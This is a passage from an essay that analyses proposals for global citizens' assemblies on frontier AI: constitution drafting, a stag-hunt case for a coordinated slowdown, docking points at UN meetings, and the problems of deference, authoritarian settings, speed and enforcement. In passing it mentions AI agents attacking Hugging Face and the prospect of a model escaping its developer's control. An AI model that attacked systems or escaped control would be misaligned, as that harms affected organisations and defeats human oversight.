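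The models that write the draft could also distort it. Landemore cites an investigation by *The Economist* that compared 25 frontier models with the World Values Survey. The models' answers often reflected more extreme values than those of the average respondent in the 88 countries surveyed, and made the world's moral opinions look less diverse than they are. She suggests having several models debate each other, which would leave a record of the positions taken and abandoned, but the same few companies would control the models. Giving independent researchers the anonymised answers would be a stronger safeguard, because they could write their own summaries and compare them with the companies' draft.

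Landemore admits that no court could enforce the finished constitution. She compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments and campaigners cite and which states damage their reputations by violating. She adds that states refusing to take part could lose access to joint safety research or to chips on favourable terms. This might work on a small country, but other states would find it hard to threaten the United States, which is home to the leading designers of AI chips. The Universal Declaration also took decades to gain its influence. The UN adopted it in 1948, and the two main treaties based on it came into force only in 1976.

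### An assembly as witness to a slowdown

The month after Landemore published this plan, she and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador and former digital minister, argued in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026) that a worldwide assembly could serve a different purpose, helping companies and governments slow down together.

They begin with two races, one between American companies and one between the United States and China. The races are connected because American companies and officials argue against binding regulation by saying that China would win if America slowed down. Ending the international race would remove that argument.

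Landemore and Tang think such races are closer to a stag hunt than to a prisoner's dilemma, which is how many people treat them. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. The stag hunt comes from a parable by Jean-Jacques Rousseau, in which a group of hunters can catch a stag only if everyone stays at their post. Any hunter can leave to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal, and then the stag escapes. All the hunters would rather have the stag, and they go after hares only when they stop trusting each other.

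Made-up numbers show how this applies to two countries. The table gives the value of each outcome to the country making the choice.

| The country's choice | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

The country should slow down if it expects its rival to slow down, because 4 is more than 3, and it should race if it expects its rival to race. If it thinks the rival will slow down with probability p, slowing down is worth 4p on average and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), so slowing down is better whenever p is above two-thirds. The country would therefore slow down without being forced to, but only if it were convinced that the rival probably would too.

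Landemore and Tang conclude that both sides need verification and a witness everyone believes. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit independent evaluators, which would provide some verification. But the companies would engage those evaluators and set the risk thresholds, so a rival company or government would have little reason to trust the evaluators' findings. Landemore and Tang propose a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both companies and governments.

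This depends on whether the race is a stag hunt. If a country values a lead over its rival at 5 instead of 3, racing is better whatever the rival does, and no witness, however trustworthy, would change that. The governments' reactions to Amodei's September 2026 call for a slowdown are not encouraging. President Trump dismissed the warnings as exaggerated, and China's foreign ministry complained of fearmongering and "vicious competition", according to Eunews' *AI, Europe Must Build the Other Road* (2026). A government that thinks the danger is exaggerated has little reason to give up a lead to avoid it.

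China was responding partly to Amodei's request that the United States keep restricting China's access to advanced chips. He also wrote that companies in democratic countries should not slow down by more than America's lead over China. He wants a wider lead to allow more caution and to strengthen America's negotiating position, but Beijing may see this as an attempt to win the race before ending it.

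Landemore and Tang could reply that an assembly might change how governments value the outcomes. If Americans heard the evidence alongside people from other countries and then asked for a slowdown, an American president might find it politically harder to race. The effect in China would be weaker, because its leaders do not have to win competitive elections.

The number of companies also matters. If five companies each have a 90% chance of keeping an agreement, independently of the others, the chance that all five keep it is only 59%. Verification would therefore have to be very good, and citizens would have to rely on technical inspectors for it because they cannot detect a hidden training run themselves. An assembly could choose the inspectors, approve the thresholds they use and question them in public, which would make their findings more believable than those of evaluators who work for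 a company.

An assembly of 100 people chosen by lottery from the world's population would have about four Americans and more than four times as many Chinese members. This is fair to individuals, but the US government might refuse to accept the assembly's verdict on American companies. Equal numbers of American and Chinese members might be more acceptable to both governments, but would give each American more weight than each Indian.

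### The Citizens' Track and the permanent assembly

A third group of proposals would attach public deliberation to existing international meetings. In 2024 Connected by Data, a British campaign organisation, and its partners Iswe and Kiito drew up options for consulting the world's citizens about AI, including a new global assembly. *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* (Patel and Wilson, 2025) lists four recommendations from this work: formal links to institutions, investment in large-scale deliberation, shared learning materials and connections with social movements.

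They also report that a permanent Global Citizens' Assembly launched in September 2024 with backing from Brazil, Ireland and Vanuatu. It was to discuss climate change first and AI from early 2026. It is unclear whether the AI discussions have taken place.

Wilson also co-wrote a 2026 white paper, which Davies summarises in *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*. The plan is to support many community assemblies and connect them with international decision-making through "docking points", where officials would hear the results and engage with them. The first opportunity was the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026, and the next is the AI summit in Geneva in 2027. Wilson and colleagues also ask funders to pay for community assemblies and for deliberation between countries.

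The Citizens' Track on AI lists about 30 supporting organisations on its website, including the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. Connected by Data is running the project temporarily. In September the organisers were holding workshops to design a toolkit for community assemblies, so they were still some way from bringing results to Geneva.

| Proposal | Money | Official mandate | Date |
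|---|---|---|---|
| Landemore's three tiers | Asks companies and governments to pay | None | First draft within months of starting, but no starting date |
| Landemore and Tang's assembly | None known | None known | None known |
| Citizens' Track | Asks funders for support | None known, but seeks a formal place in UN meetings | Aims for the Geneva summit in 2027 |
| Permanent Global Citizens' Assembly | No AI budget known | Three governments back it, but it has no known power over AI companies | AI discussions planned for early 2026 |

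The permanent assembly has the most official support, but none of its three named backers is home to a leading frontier AI company. Ireland hosts the European headquarters of several large technology companies and helps make EU law, so it could give the assembly some indirect influence.

### Deferring to an assembly

Even a well-run world assembly leaves out nearly everyone. In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), the philosopher Cristina Lafont objects to giving mini-publics the power to decide because other citizens would have to defer to them blindly.

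Suppose 60% of the world's people want to stop a training run. In a representative assembly of 100, 60 members initially agree, but after several weeks of briefings and discussion only 30 still do, and the assembly lets the run go ahead. Someone outside the assembly who wants to stop the run has not heard the arguments that changed the members' minds and cannot vote the members out. The organisers can't reassure this person that the assembly reflects public opinion, because it no longer does. They can say that its members are now better informed, but experts say the same about themselves when they ask the public to trust them.

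Lafont accepts mini-publics that help other people make up their own minds. Similarly, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* calls for more attention to enduring publics and less to temporary assemblies. Landemore's plan meets this concern where it includes referendums. In Ireland, for example, an assembly recommended legalising abortion, and voters decided the question in a 2018 referendum. But no institution can hold a global referendum.

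Supporters can also let more people deliberate. Anyone could hold a community assembly using the Global Assembly's materials, and 1,300 people in at least 41 countries took part. That was 13 times the size of the main assembly, but only about one in six million of the world's population.

A more persuasive reply is that people already must defer to AI companies, whose reasoning they often cannot see and whose leaders they did not choose. An assembly that published its evidence and arguments would require less blind trust. This justifies preferring its judgement to a company's, but Lafont would be right to object if organisers claimed that everyone had in effect agreed. The objection matters less if the assembly only reports whether companies are keeping a promise, because others can check its evidence.

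### Speaking freely under authoritarian governments

A worldwide assembly has to include people who could get into trouble for what they say. Leaving out China would make the assembly much less representative and give Beijing an easy reason to reject the result. But a Chinese member might hesitate to criticise a national AI programme, and the other members could not tell whether silence meant agreement.

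Mellier and Wilson reply that the Global Assembly worked with participants in authoritarian countries as well as democracies, using local hosts who knew the conditions. China also has precedents. In 2005, officials in Zeguo township used a deliberative poll to choose among about 30 public works projects. But these officials wanted advice on roads and sewers, and a discussion about stopping a strategically important technology would be much more sensitive.

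The Global Assembly's reliance on hosts could make this worse. The host who interpreted for a member heard what that member said, so members could answer honestly only if they trusted their host as well as the other participants. Translation software would reduce the need for a host in the room, but the authorities might still monitor the connection.

Organisers could at least protect people's votes. Curato and colleagues identified the members they interviewed only by region, and withheld some interviewers' names because they would have revealed members' countries. An assembly on AI could do the same with its results. Its organisers could also calculate the outcome with and without the votes of members from countries where criticism is dangerous. If the outcome was the same both ways, self-censorship could not have decided the vote directly, though it might still have influenced the discussion.

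### Slow deliberation and early verdicts

The Global Assembly took almost six months from the lottery to the last session. If an assembly on the same schedule had started when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, it would have still been in progress during two pauses in OpenAI's training, the release of Astra, and Anthropic's announcement of its own pause on 30 November.

Landemore proposes producing a rough draft quickly and improving it if there is time. Xiyue would have assemblies set limits before an emergency, so that officials can respond quickly within them. Cambridge delayed the risky experiments until its residents had finished deliberating. Such a delay is the best solution for a planned training run, but it requires power over the company.

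A quick consultation risks giving lasting authority to poorly informed conclusions. In February 2025 Missions Publiques, a French think tank, announced an international coalition to hold citizens' assemblies on AI, with Yale and Stanford as partners. One observer concerned about AI safety feared that participants would hear little about catastrophic risk and that politicians would treat their conclusions as settled. Similarly, a world climate assembly in the early 1970s might have concluded that air pollution was urgent and global warming could wait, and governments might have cited that conclusion for years.

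An early verdict could also be too cautious. If Cambridge had permanently banned recombinant DNA research when the mayor first raised the alarm, it might have lost the biotechnology industry that later developed there.

In Landemore's plan, each tier can replace the previous tier's conclusions. This would reduce this danger if the later tiers took place, but the first tier is the cheapest, and a company or government that liked its result would have little reason to pay for the others. The organisers should therefore raise the money for a second round before publishing the first, and give the first result an expiry date. They should also name events that would reopen the question sooner, such as a model escaping its developer's control. Publishing the briefing would let later readers check whether participants were told about catastrophic risk.

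### Getting someone to act

The most serious weakness of these proposals is that nobody has to obey the result. The Global Assembly had the UN Secretary-General's endorsement and a place at the conference, but its organisers doubt that it had much effect on institutions.

Mellier and Wilson assume that institutions will not carry out citizens' proposals without outside pressure, so they want assembly members to work with national delegations while social movements campaign for the recommendations. *Where next for global climate deliberation* argues for a permanent role for citizens in climate governance, partly to counter vested interests. Unlike a one-off assembly, a permanent one could ask the same governments each year what they had done.

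Pressure works best on an institution that has the power to act. The US government or the company could stop a training run, while a UN meeting could only discuss an assembly's recommendations about it. Frazier's proposed council would use federal contracts to give Americans some of that leverage, but the global proposals include no similar mechanism.

Before an assembly met, a group of governments that regulate AI could promise to put its recommendations to their parliaments within a fixed time. A company could also act first by agreeing to delay one planned training run until an outside assembly had reported, up to an agreed limit of, say, three months. The company would still make the final decision, as companies did in their own consultations, but someone outside it would write the question put to the assembly.
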